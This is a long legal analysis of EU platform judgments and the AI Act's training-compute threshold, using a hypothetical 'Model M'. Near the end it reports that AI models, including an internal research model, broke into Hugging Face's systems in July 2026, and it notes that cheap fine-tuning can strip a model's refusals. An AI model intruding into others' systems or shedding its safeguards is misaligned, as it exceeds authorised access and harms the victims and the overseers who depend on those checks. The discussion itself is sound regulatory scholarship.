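In September 2025 the General Court dismissed Zalando's case (T-348/23). It agreed with Zalando that direct sales were not a platform service, because the information came from Zalando itself. But Zalando could not identify which of its 83 million visitors had seen outside sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed to it. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that an item sold both by Zalando and by a partner had a single product page, and customers learned who the seller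 was only after choosing details such as the size.

A company that cannot separate the relevant part of its business from the rest may have all of it counted, which gives companies a reason to keep good records. It would be unfair to extend that rule very far to AI models, because Model M's provider cannot know how many pupils use the tutor unless the tutoring company tells it, whereas Zalando designed its own product pages and could have recorded what visitors saw.

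The court also rejected Zalando's complaints about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. It stressed that a marketplace of this size can expose a significant part of the Union's population to dangerous or illegal products.

### Amazon and the harmless shop

Amazon did not dispute its published figure of more than 45 million users. In Case T-367/23 it challenged the law itself, arguing that the Digital Services Act breached its Charter rights by imposing duties meant for social networks on online shops. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025) dismissed the whole action in November.

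The court accepted that the duties restrict the freedom to conduct a business. A very large platform must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for an independent audit, publish an archive of its advertisements, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, give researchers access to some of its data and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. But the legislature has broad discretion in consumer protection, so the court asked only whether the rule was manifestly inappropriate.

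Amazon argued mainly that a shop poses no systemic risk because shops, unlike banks, do not depend on one another so closely that the failure of one can bring down others. The court replied that the Digital Services Act covers risks to society that could affect a large part of the population, and that a single shop can cause such risks. Model M's provider would have a somewhat better argument, because under the AI Act a systemic risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

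Amazon added that the advertisements and reviews on its site are mostly about products, so they pose little threat to elections or public health. But Amazon's advertising terms banned political campaigns, religious advocacy and misleading content, and the court took these bans as a sign that such material could appear. This reasoning is rather harsh, because it treats a sensible precaution as evidence against the company that took it. It also shows only that misuse is possible, without establishing how often it happens.

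The court had a stronger argument about illegal goods. Amazon admitted that sellers could offer them on marketplaces and did not dispute that some were on its own site despite its efforts to remove them. It said that its checks worked well, but the court answered that a platform of this size could still expose many people to illegal content in future, even if its past checks had been effective. A model provider that points to its record of blocking harmful requests may get the same answer.

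### Milder alternatives and comparisons with rivals

Amazon proposed several less restrictive rules. Under the lenient standard, a milder option could not by itself make the law invalid, but the General Court still examined each proposal and found it less effective.

The court thought that exempting marketplaces would leave their risks untouched. Limiting the advertising archive to researchers and authorities would stop journalists and consumer groups from checking how advertisers target people, including children. The alternative most interesting for AI was to replace the fixed number with qualitative criteria, or to let a company rebut the presumption that its size makes it risky. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria in its impact assessment and rejected them because case-by-case decisions would be slower, more expensive and less certain. The court counted delay and the use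 of Commission staff as losses of effectiveness.

That reasoning is convincing only if individual assessment is slow, which neither Amazon nor the trade association supporting it disputed. A challenger who could show that a quick and cheap test identifies the risky companies would have a much stronger case.

Amazon's argument about cost was little stronger. It said that the Commission had underestimated the burden and that it would have to make complex changes to its computer systems, but it did not estimate their cost. The court added that consumer protection can justify even significant losses. It cited the 2024 judgment on lorries for the rule that an impact assessment does not bind the legislature, but did not apply the reasoning that had led to the annulment of the vehicle-return rule in that judgment.

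Amazon argued that the law breached equal treatment, both by treating different businesses alike and by treating similar ones differently. Under the lenient standard, a distinction is unlawful only if it is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. The court saw no need to separate shops from social networks, since both can create risks that the law covers. A large marketplace can expose more people to illegal goods, even if such goods are more common on small ones, as Amazon claimed. The law could exempt retailers that sell only their own goods because they know what is on their sites, whereas a marketplace may spread illegal content without knowing it. Model M's provider resembles the marketplace because it does not know everything that its customers build.

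The court reviewed the disclosure of confidential business information more strictly, under the Charter right to private life, and applied all three steps of the proportionality test. It again ruled against Amazon. The archive covered only advertising, which brought in 7% of Amazon's revenue, and did not reveal how successful an advertisement had been. Researchers had to show that they could keep data confidential, and Amazon suggested no alternative to giving them access.

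Both judgments come from the lower of the two courts. MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) reported on the day of the first judgment that Zalando would appeal, arguing that its selected range of goods creates no systemic risk. Appeals are limited to points of law, and the deadline of two months and ten days has passed for both companies. Before relying on either judgment, a company or authority should check the Court of Justice's register for an appeal.

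### The case for and against a proxy

A fixed numerical threshold has practical advantages. A company can work out whether the duties apply to it, competitors of the same size are treated the same, and the authority can act before anyone has been harmed. It also leaves fewer judgments to dispute. Zalando could argue about how to count its users, but an argument about how dangerous its online shop was would have taken much longer.

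The disadvantage is that a numerical threshold always misclassifies some companies, catching large but harmless ones and missing small but dangerous ones. Companies near the threshold may also hold back their growth or arrange their figures to stay below it. And the threshold can become a worse indicator of risk over time while remaining in the law.

Courts tolerate a good deal of imprecision in rules based on property or size, but the consequences of crossing the threshold matter. Most of the duties in these cases required a company to supply information or look for risks. A platform that finds few risks should have little to mitigate, although it must still bear fixed costs such as the audit and the fee. If exceeding 45 million users led to a ban on selling certain goods, the weak connection between size and danger in an individual case would be much harder to defend.

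A rule based on property or size is also easier to justify as proportionate if companies have a way out of it. REACH lets companies avoid some tests by showing that exposure is insignificant, and a platform loses its designation if it stays below 45 million users for a year. The AI Act goes further by letting the provider of a model above the compute threshold argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, which is close to what Amazon wanted. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A court that accepted the more rigid platform rule would have little reason to annul the AI Act's rule for being too rigid.

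### How training compute differs

A more promising objection is that tonnage and user numbers are rough measures of exposure, while training compute measures something else. In the sum of *n × p × s* used earlier for the magnets, tonnage and user numbers stand in for *n*, the number of products or people involved. If a shop sells a faulty charger, more visitors mean more people who might buy it. The General Court accepted that without needing a scientific study.

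Training compute measures how much calculation went into training a model. It does not measure how widely the model is used, so a compute threshold could cover a model with ten users and miss one trained with far less compute that is in every school in Europe. An authority that relies on compute must also prove that more compute produces more dangerous abilities, which an authority that relies on tested capability does not have to prove. The link between compute and dangerous abilities can fail, because one developer may use its compute badly and another may reach the same ability with much less.

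But exposure would be a poor proxy for some of the harms that worry legislators most. One criminal group with a model that can break into hospital networks could do enormous damage even if the model had hardly any other users. A threshold based on user numbers would miss that model, whereas one based on compute might catch it. The number of users is a much better proxy for fraud, or for harm from chatbots that mislead children. Annex XIII allows for both kinds of harm by listing both compute and a model's reach, which it presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

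Whether the proxy suits the aim therefore depends on the harm the Commission names. If the Commission cites cyberattacks, the amount of compute is at least relevant. If it cites damage to public debate and Model M has few users in the Union, the provider could fairly argue that compute is the wrong measure.

The comparison with chemicals also weakens over time. Scientists may learn more about nickel carbonate, but the substance does not change. Model M can gain abilities after release if someone fine-tunes it or connects it to a browser and a program that runs code, and its provider can make it safer by adding a filter. These changes do not affect the compute already spent on the original model, whereas a platform has to publish a new user count at least every six months.

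The titanium dioxide classification suggests a partial remedy. Whatever its scientific faults, it covered only powder with enough fine particles, and only exposure by inhalation. A finding about Model M could be equally specific, stating the version, the tools it had and whether its safeguards were on. The provider would then know which changes require a new assessment, and a court would know which product the evidence describes.

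## Testing the training-compute threshold

The AI Act uses training compute to identify models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. At the suitability step, a court examines whether a threshold of 10²⁵ operations helps to find those models and treats similar models alike. Judges have accepted tonnage and user numbers as rough guides to risk, so training compute need not be a precise guide. But negotiators settled on the figure in December 2023, and developers have since changed both how much computation they use and how much capability they get from it.

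### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters the category if technical evidence shows that it has high-impact capabilities or if it is designated by decision. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have these capabilities, so nobody has to test it first.

Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. To get an exception, the provider must ask for it in the notification and show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

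The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII* (reproduced by Prighter), which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the kinds of input and output. The Commission must also keep a current public list of all models with systemic risk, where readers can check whether it has designated a particular model.

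Providers have a right to request a reassessment after six months only if the Commission designated their model under Annex XIII. On a literal reading, the provider of a model classified by its training compute can contest the classification only once, at notification. This is odd because the standard for classification is set by the most advanced models, and a model can fall well behind those within a year or two.

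### Counting the operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the usual estimate of training compute. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore needs roughly *6 × N × D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

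For Model M, that is 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is more than three times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

*N* includes only the parameters that are active for each token. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through a small part of the network. If Model M had 400 billion parameters but used only 40 billion for each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations and the presumption would not apply.

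The estimate is usually close. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost the same size as Model M, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. A provider can also start from the hardware and multiply the chips' running time by the speed they actually reached. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the Commission's example of a model that trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and used 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

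The two methods' estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. Model M would be above the threshold even if its true training compute were half the estimate. The 70-billion-parameter model's classification is less certain, because doubling its estimate would put it above the threshold, at 1.26 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Disputes are more likely to be about the legal question of which operations count. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total includes computation the developer uses to improve the model before deployment through pre-training (the main training on a large body of text), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

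### What the figure no longer captures

The scientific case for the threshold is that language models predict text better when developers train them with more compute. Erben and colleagues show this pattern across 231 models. Compute is less closely linked to the things a regulator cares about. It is only loosely related to average performance over many tasks and is a poor guide to performance on any single task. Erben and colleagues concede that the relationship between capability and systemic risk is "poorly understood".

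Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, makes the figure harder to interpret. Suppose Model M's provider uses it to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating one trillion tokens with Model M would take 8 × 10²³ operations. The smaller model's total would then be about 7.1 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. If Model M generated all 15 trillion tokens, that alone would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and put the smaller model over the threshold. The recital does not address cases where a different company generates the tokens and pays for the computation.

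Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, expect a distilled model to inherit at least some of the larger model's risks. (Their think tank, CERRE, had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft for the project.) They also report that, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a distilled model counts as part of the original model's lifecycle if the original provider distils it, but not if another company does. Providers of two nearly identical models could therefore have different duties. This is inconsistent, although the Commission could correct it in a serious case by designating the other company's model.

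Fine-tuning can add a specific ability with very little computation. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Model M, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the threshold for a new model. If the hiring company fine-tuned Model M on one billion tokens, it would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, a five-thousandth of the amount needed to become the provider.

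The threshold does not count computation at run time. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, many models have written out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which helps them with hard problems. If Model M wrote 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, it would use a hundred times as much computation on the question, but its training compute would still be 3.6 × 10²⁵.

Training compute still matters. Fine-tuning and long reasoning work best on a model that has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so a model trained with very little compute is still unlikely to be among the best. But training compute has become a much poorer guide to the differences between models near the threshold.

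### Old models above the line and capable ones below it

Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest models when Meta released it in July 2024. The Act still presumes that Llama matches or exceeds the most advanced models, although it is far behind the best models of December 2026. Model M has almost the same training compute. Its provider may have used better data and methods, but the compute figure alone is now weak evidence that Model M is near the frontier.

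The number of models above the training-compute threshold has been growing. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, reports about 25 in 2025. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the cumulative total for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is wide enough to make planning difficult. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

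This growth was predictable. Between 2018 and 2024, the training compute of notable models increased four- to fivefold a year. If that pace continued, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use roughly 60 to 125 times as much compute as those of late 2023. A fixed threshold would then cover more and more models that are no longer advanced.

The best-known model that the threshold missed came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and R1 competed with the best American models of early 2025. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's training compute was used after pre-training. Even with that included, R1 would have been well below the threshold.

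Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would have covered R1, but Carey counts 63 models at that level in December 2024, and most of them were surely less capable. The Commission can better address missed models by classifying them on test results or designating them under Annex XIII. A court would therefore probably be less concerned about R1 than about old models above the current threshold, which can leave the category only if the provider's rebuttal succeeds or the Commission raises the threshold.

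### ESM3 and the requirement of language

The threshold misses some models for a different reason. ESM3, a family of biology models from the company EvolutionaryScale, predicts the rest of a protein from part of its sequence, shape or function, so scientists can use it to design new proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) worry that attackers could use it too. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and weaponising the agent. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they did no experiments. Other researchers they cite doubt that current biology tools add much to the real-world risk.

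The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model is more than 10²³ operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. ESM3 instead generates proteins. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Its guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of models that are not general-purpose.

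Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, is well above 10²³ operations. That appears to be a mistake. They give 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens for this version, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching the 1.07 × 10²⁴ they report would have required about 165 passes through the data. That figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable version meets neither part of the indicator, and it would still be below the compute threshold if the language requirement were removed.

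The indicator does not bind the courts, and the Act itself is less clear. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, so the legislature evidently had biology in mind when it wrote the criteria for designation. But a general-purpose model has to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and it is doubtful whether several tasks that all concern proteins are enough. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read the definition broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines. They also consider amending the Act so that a specialised model can be classified as posing systemic risk, and using other laws, such as export controls.

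Model M's provider could use ESM3 to argue that the rules are inconsistent, much as the toy maker complained about magnets sold as costume jewellery. This argument would matter most if the Commission relied on biological weapons alone to justify a duty on Model M. The Commission could reply that a chatbot can guide a novice through many stages of a project, whereas ESM3 is mainly useful to someone who already understands proteins. That difference is plausible, but it is smaller if the novice can ask a chatbot how to use ESM3. A legislature may also start by regulating one group of products, as the Court of Justice accepted for fuel additives in Afton. The gap in the rules is therefore a fairly weak reason to annul them for other models, though it is a good reason to write rules for biology models.

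### Is 10²⁵ arbitrary?

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) objects to the training-compute threshold. CCIA Europe, an industry association, supported his research. He argues that risk also depends on how people use a model, how its developer designed it and how well the training went, and that models trained with less compute can be just as risky. He also says that France and Germany lobbied for the figure to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. He thinks the rule should regulate the risk of an application instead of a technology.

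If the lobbying claim is true, it matters, because favouring European companies is not a legitimate aim for a safety rule. But a court would need more than evidence that two governments wanted a particular number. Nearly all legislation involves bargaining, and this threshold applies to every provider wherever it is based. A European start-up also loses its advantage as soon as it trains a model that crosses the threshold.

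A stronger objection is that the number is unexplained. The user threshold for platforms is tied to the Union's population, whereas recital 111 explains why compute is relevant but not why the threshold should be 10²⁵. In Afton, the Court of Justice accepted a similar lack of explanation, partly because the MMT limits were provisional. Recital 111 likewise calls the compute threshold "initial", but this supports the legislature's case only if someone eventually revises it.

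Carey makes the more fundamental objection that the AI Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty. On this account, legislators did not know what general-purpose models would do, so they created the category and left companies and regulators to define it later. The compute threshold makes the category look precise but does not identify the harm the law is meant to prevent. Carey describes such rules with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase "empty formula-like obscurity".

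Carey goes too far in saying that the threshold wrongly implies that models below it carry no systemic risk, because the Act lets the Commission designate such models. The main point is sound, and it matters for suitability, because nobody can judge how well a threshold works against an unspecified harm. It matters less for a duty to notify or investigate, which is partly meant to identify possible harms. Carey's objection would be very hard to answer if the Commission ordered Model M's provider to block a capability, citing only the compute figure.

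Supporters of the threshold have two practical replies. The first is that it is easy to check and can be applied before a model is trained. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that training a large model takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computation up front. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins. No test of a finished model can give a regulator that much warning, but the warning is limited because there is no trained model to examine at that stage.

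The other reply is that a provider can rebut the presumption, which Amazon could not do under the platform rules. But Article 52 allows rebuttals to succeed only "exceptionally". That is reasonable if nearly all models above the threshold are close to the frontier. If most are several generations old, the Commission could not fairly treat requests to exempt them as unusual. Meyers and colleagues add that a simple number was most useful at the start, when the AI Office had little experience, and that the need for it should decline as the Office learns to judge models directly.

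### Whether to move the line

The obvious remedy is a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ because they think the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could then examine properly, and they propose a review twice a year. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same figure for its reporting duties. Model M would fall well below a threshold of 10²⁶.

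Improved methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger would therefore have to fall over time, whereas one meant to catch only the leading models would have to rise. Recital 111 mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the figure. Better algorithms favour a lower threshold, while more efficient hardware favours a higher one because cheaper computation lets more developers cross the existing threshold.

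The Act's definition supports raising the training-compute threshold, because it measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models. The aim of preventing harm gives some reason not to raise it. A model that could help someone attack a hospital in 2024 does not become harmless when better models appear, although the hospital may have improved its defences since. The Commission should therefore say which purpose the threshold serves before changing it.

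The EU could also rely less on compute. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities* combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a small number of overall scores. This comes much closer to measuring the high-impact capabilities the Act covers, but it works only once there is a model to test, and the scores are only as good as the benchmarks. The proposal is one of six studies by outside experts, including the one by Erben and colleagues, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Joint Research Centre, 2025). None of the six represents the Commission's position.

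*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* suggests combining a capability trigger with safety tests, but notes that these tests are still in development. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, to account for harms such as bias that grow with the number of users.

By April 2026 experts and several EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to doing so. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page later described the threshold as "currently under review". The amendment of July 2026 left it at 10²⁵. Waiting helps companies in some ways, because they plan training runs months ahead and need to know the rules. But it also meant that enforcement began in August 2026 with a figure the Commission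 was reconsidering.

This delay probably does not make the threshold unlawful, because the figure was a reasonable way to find the leading models when the legislature adopted it in 2024. But under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A provider could argue that the Commission has neglected this duty and can no longer rely on the presumption. The Commission would answer that it is entitled to decide when a change is necessary, and judges would most likely give it some time, particularly while a review is under way.

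Model M's provider would do better to argue from its own model's capabilities. Suppose it notifies the Commission and submits benchmark results showing that Model M is two years behind the leading models, even with plenty of run-time computation and the usual tools. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them should not be classified as having systemic risk. A model's abilities are surely among the "specific characteristics" that Article 52 mentions, so the Commission would be straining the text if it objected, as it might, that being out of date is not one of them.

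The Commission could still reject the results if, for instance, the provider had left out the tests on which Model M does best. But it has to examine the provider's evidence with the care the Court required in the Munich microscope case, so it could not simply reply that 3.6 × 10²⁵ is more than 10²⁵.

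## Looking for a less restrictive alternative along the supply chain

At the necessity step, a court compares a measure with less restrictive ones that would work equally well. The alternative to a duty on a model's provider is usually a duty on someone further down the supply chain, such as the company that builds the model into a product or the organisation that uses the product (the "deployer" in the AI Act).

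The authority could compare the toy maker's label and childproof box with the ban on strong magnets because all three concerned the same toy and the same injury. If Model M's provider argues that its customers should do the testing, the comparison depends on who those customers are and what they build. The hiring company can probably test its own tool very well, but nobody can predict how well a company that does not exist yet will test a product that has not been thought of. A court can therefore compare duties for a particular harm, but it can hardly do so for everything Model M might do.

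It is also unclear whose burden counts. Moving a duty from Model M's provider to its customers helps the provider, but a thousand companies may then each run a test that one company could have run once. In German constitutional law, an alternative is not milder if it burdens third parties more heavily. The Court of Justice does not seem to have stated this rule as clearly, but its judgment on polymers in S.P.C.M. gives it some support. The Court accepted a duty on the ingredients partly because there were far fewer of them than finished products.

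The Commission has fewer alternatives than the legislature had. The Parliament and the Council could have placed a duty anywhere in the chain, but the AI Office mostly has power over model providers and cannot choose to regulate the hiring company instead. It should still check whether another law already requires the hiring company to prevent the same harm. If so, an order to Model M's provider may add cost but very little protection.

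### The case for regulating uses only

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its uses, and Ebers thinks the later rules for general-purpose models are inconsistent with that approach. He argues that a provider cannot foresee, assess and mitigate the concrete risks of a model that others can use for many purposes in many fields. But the hiring company knows who applies, for which jobs, and how a wrong ranking would harm an applicant. Regulating uses also avoids burdening harmless products, while a duty on Model M can raise the price of every product built on it.

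Ebers accepts that providers should document their models for the companies that build on them, since those companies need to know a model's capabilities and limits. But he thinks several duties in Article 53 go further than necessary. He objects, for example, to the duty to describe methods for detecting bias, because bias depends on context. He cites Google's Gemini, which produced ethnically diverse but historically inaccurate pictures, including black Vikings and female popes. He is right about context, but the Act only requires the provider to describe its methods where applicable, not to make the model unbiased in every setting. A company building a hiring tool on the model can use that description to plan its own tests.

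Ebers's objection to the duty to inform downstream providers is stronger. Model M's provider must give information to any company that "intends" to build the model into a system, and a competitor could easily pretend to intend this. Ebers adds that the information matters mainly to makers of high-risk systems. Requiring the provider to inform only those makers would clearly be less restrictive. It would also be somewhat less effective, because a company may need to know a model's weaknesses before it decides what to build, and a tutor that is not high-risk can still mislead pupils. The Act also lets providers protect trade secrets, which reduces the damage a false request can do. The duty would probably pass a lenient review, though the AI Office could reasonably accept a shorter file for low-risk products.

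Ebers also objects to the copyright policy, which he considers unrelated to safety, health and fundamental rights. This is his weakest example. The Charter protects intellectual property, so copyright is a matter of fundamental rights. The duty also has no good downstream substitute, because only the developer can leave a book out of the training data. The tutoring company receives Model M after it has been trained.

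Ebers is more worried about Article 55. Systemic risks are not tied to any use, and the Act describes them by their impact on the market or society rather than by the probability of a particular harm. Providers therefore do not know what to mitigate. As a remedy, he called in 2024 for a code of practice that would specify the risks, supported by a common method for assessing them.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, partly does this. It lists four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. A provider that has not signed the code still has only the Act's general wording to follow.

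### What only the model's provider can do

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes dividing duties along the supply chain by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A model's provider controls the training data and the built-in safeguards, while a deployer controls who uses the product and whether a person checks its output. The provider can foresee that a model may write malware, and an employer that deploys a hiring tool can foresee that it may discriminate.

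Providers and customers also differ in what they can do. If a model sometimes repeats personal data from its training set, the provider can change the training or add a filter, but a customer can only deal with the outputs it sees. But a hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients, which the provider could not do for every hospital.

Teichmann's remaining principle, benefit, is that companies that profit from AI should bear responsibility for its effects. That may be fair, but it does not help with necessity, because Model M's provider may earn more from the hiring tool than anyone else and still be worse than the hiring company at finding unfair rankings. Profit is more relevant at the balancing step, when a court asks how heavy a burden is for the company bearing it.

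The other three principles support a division based on the difference between hazard and risk. The provider can discover much of what Model M is capable of, whatever people use it for. The hiring company knows much more about how likely and how serious a particular harm is. Ebers is therefore largely right that providers cannot foresee concrete risks, but that does not mean they cannot find hazards. Teichmann makes the opposite mistake in saying that Article 53 requires providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes". That phrase comes from Annex IV, which covers high-risk systems and ties those outcomes to the system's intended purpose.

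Lack of access is a good argument for upstream duties, but it is easy to overstate. Without access to the parameters, the hiring company can still send Model M pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings. If the rankings are unfair, it can rewrite its instructions to the model, add a human check or stop using Model M for ranking. However, it cannot retrain Model M, and it may not notice when the provider replaces the model with a new version. Requiring the provider to announce such changes would help the hiring company a great deal and place little burden on the provider.

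Regulating uses works worst when the user is malicious. A law can require the hiring company to test for discrimination, but someone attacking a hospital's network is already breaking the law and will not comply with a duty to assess risks. The remaining options are a duty on Model M's provider, a duty on the companies that resell access to the model, and better defences for hospitals. Better defences restrict the provider least, but nobody can expect every hospital to be secure by the time the next model comes out.

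### Exemptions and lighter duties

The Act already contains several milder alternatives for particular providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the conditions for the one that covers open-source models. Anyone must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and its parameters, architecture and information on its use must be public. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The provider may add safety restrictions if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

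Open-source providers that qualify for the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's parameters may reveal little about that data. This applies the necessity test fairly precisely, since the exemption mainly removes the duties for which openness is a substitute.

The guidelines also withhold the exemption if the provider makes money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use or by offering it only on its own website with advertisements. Transparency alone cannot justify this condition, because other companies can inspect public parameters and documents just as well whether or not large customers pay. The Act's other reason for the exemption, encouraging research and innovation, explains the condition better.

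Teichmann attributes the lighter duties to loss of control, since a developer cannot supervise a model that anyone can download. But a developer can still write documentation after release. When a model has a dangerous capability, loss of control is a reason to take more care before release, because nobody can recall the copies. It therefore makes sense that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

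The relief for small firms is more modest. Recital 109 calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, and Article 56(5) says that reporting under the codes should reflect differences in size and capacity. A start-up can hardly produce the same paperwork as a company with a large legal department, so it makes sense to simplify its reports. But its model can be just as dangerous as a large company's, so size is a poor reason to skip a test for a serious hazard.

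### When a customer becomes a provider

A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is the use of more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. It concedes that few modifications may currently reach this threshold.

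If a company does not know and cannot estimate the training compute of a model with systemic risk, the guidelines instead use a third of the Act's threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a company fine-tunes Model M with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. If it knows that the original training took 3.6 × 10²⁵, it remains a customer, because its fine-tuning used well under a third of that amount. If Model M's provider has kept that figure secret, the same company may become the provider of a model with systemic risk. Model M's provider could avoid this by telling its customers the figure.

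A new provider's duties under Article 53 cover only its modification. For example, it adds information about its own training data to the existing documentation and does not have to document all of Model M again. The guidelines do not explicitly set the same limit for Article 55. The necessity test is a good argument for applying it there too, because the company that modified the model is well placed to assess the change but may be unable to test the whole model.

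A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider because the one-third threshold is only indicative, but the modifier would have little warning. The problem is smaller for Model M, whose parameters stay with its provider. The guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so fine-tuning through Model M's interface might remain its provider's responsibility.

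Duties can also move down the chain even if no one modifies the model. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the Union from its market but a European company builds the model into a product sold there, the European company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. This closes a loophole, but the company may lack the training records and access it needs to comply. If it cannot get them, its only safe choice may be to use another model.

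### Models that stay inside the company

A model that its developer uses only internally has no downstream customers, so the usual alternative of regulating downstream companies is unavailable. The developer is both the provider and the user, so a duty on the developer is usually the only AI-specific measure available. But proportionality only limits the powers that the Act gives the Commission, so the Commission must first show that the Act covers internal use.

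The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026) reports in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

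The duties apply to models that a provider places on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97 also excludes a company's own model when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if it is essential to such a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the Union.

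Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers the question open but sees another route. A developer that uses a model for real work normally connects it to tools and data, and so builds an AI system. If it puts that system into service for its own staff, the model inside counts as placed on the market under recital 97. The main obstacles are the exceptions for systems and models that serve only scientific research and development, and for testing before release. Recitals also have limited force. As Ebers notes, the Court of Justice does not let a recital override a law's articles, and "placing on the market" is a strange description of a company using its own model.

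Geography also limits Pistillo's argument, which is easiest to apply when staff in the Union use the system. A developer that runs an internal model only in California, and sends none of the model's output to Europe, would be much harder to reach.

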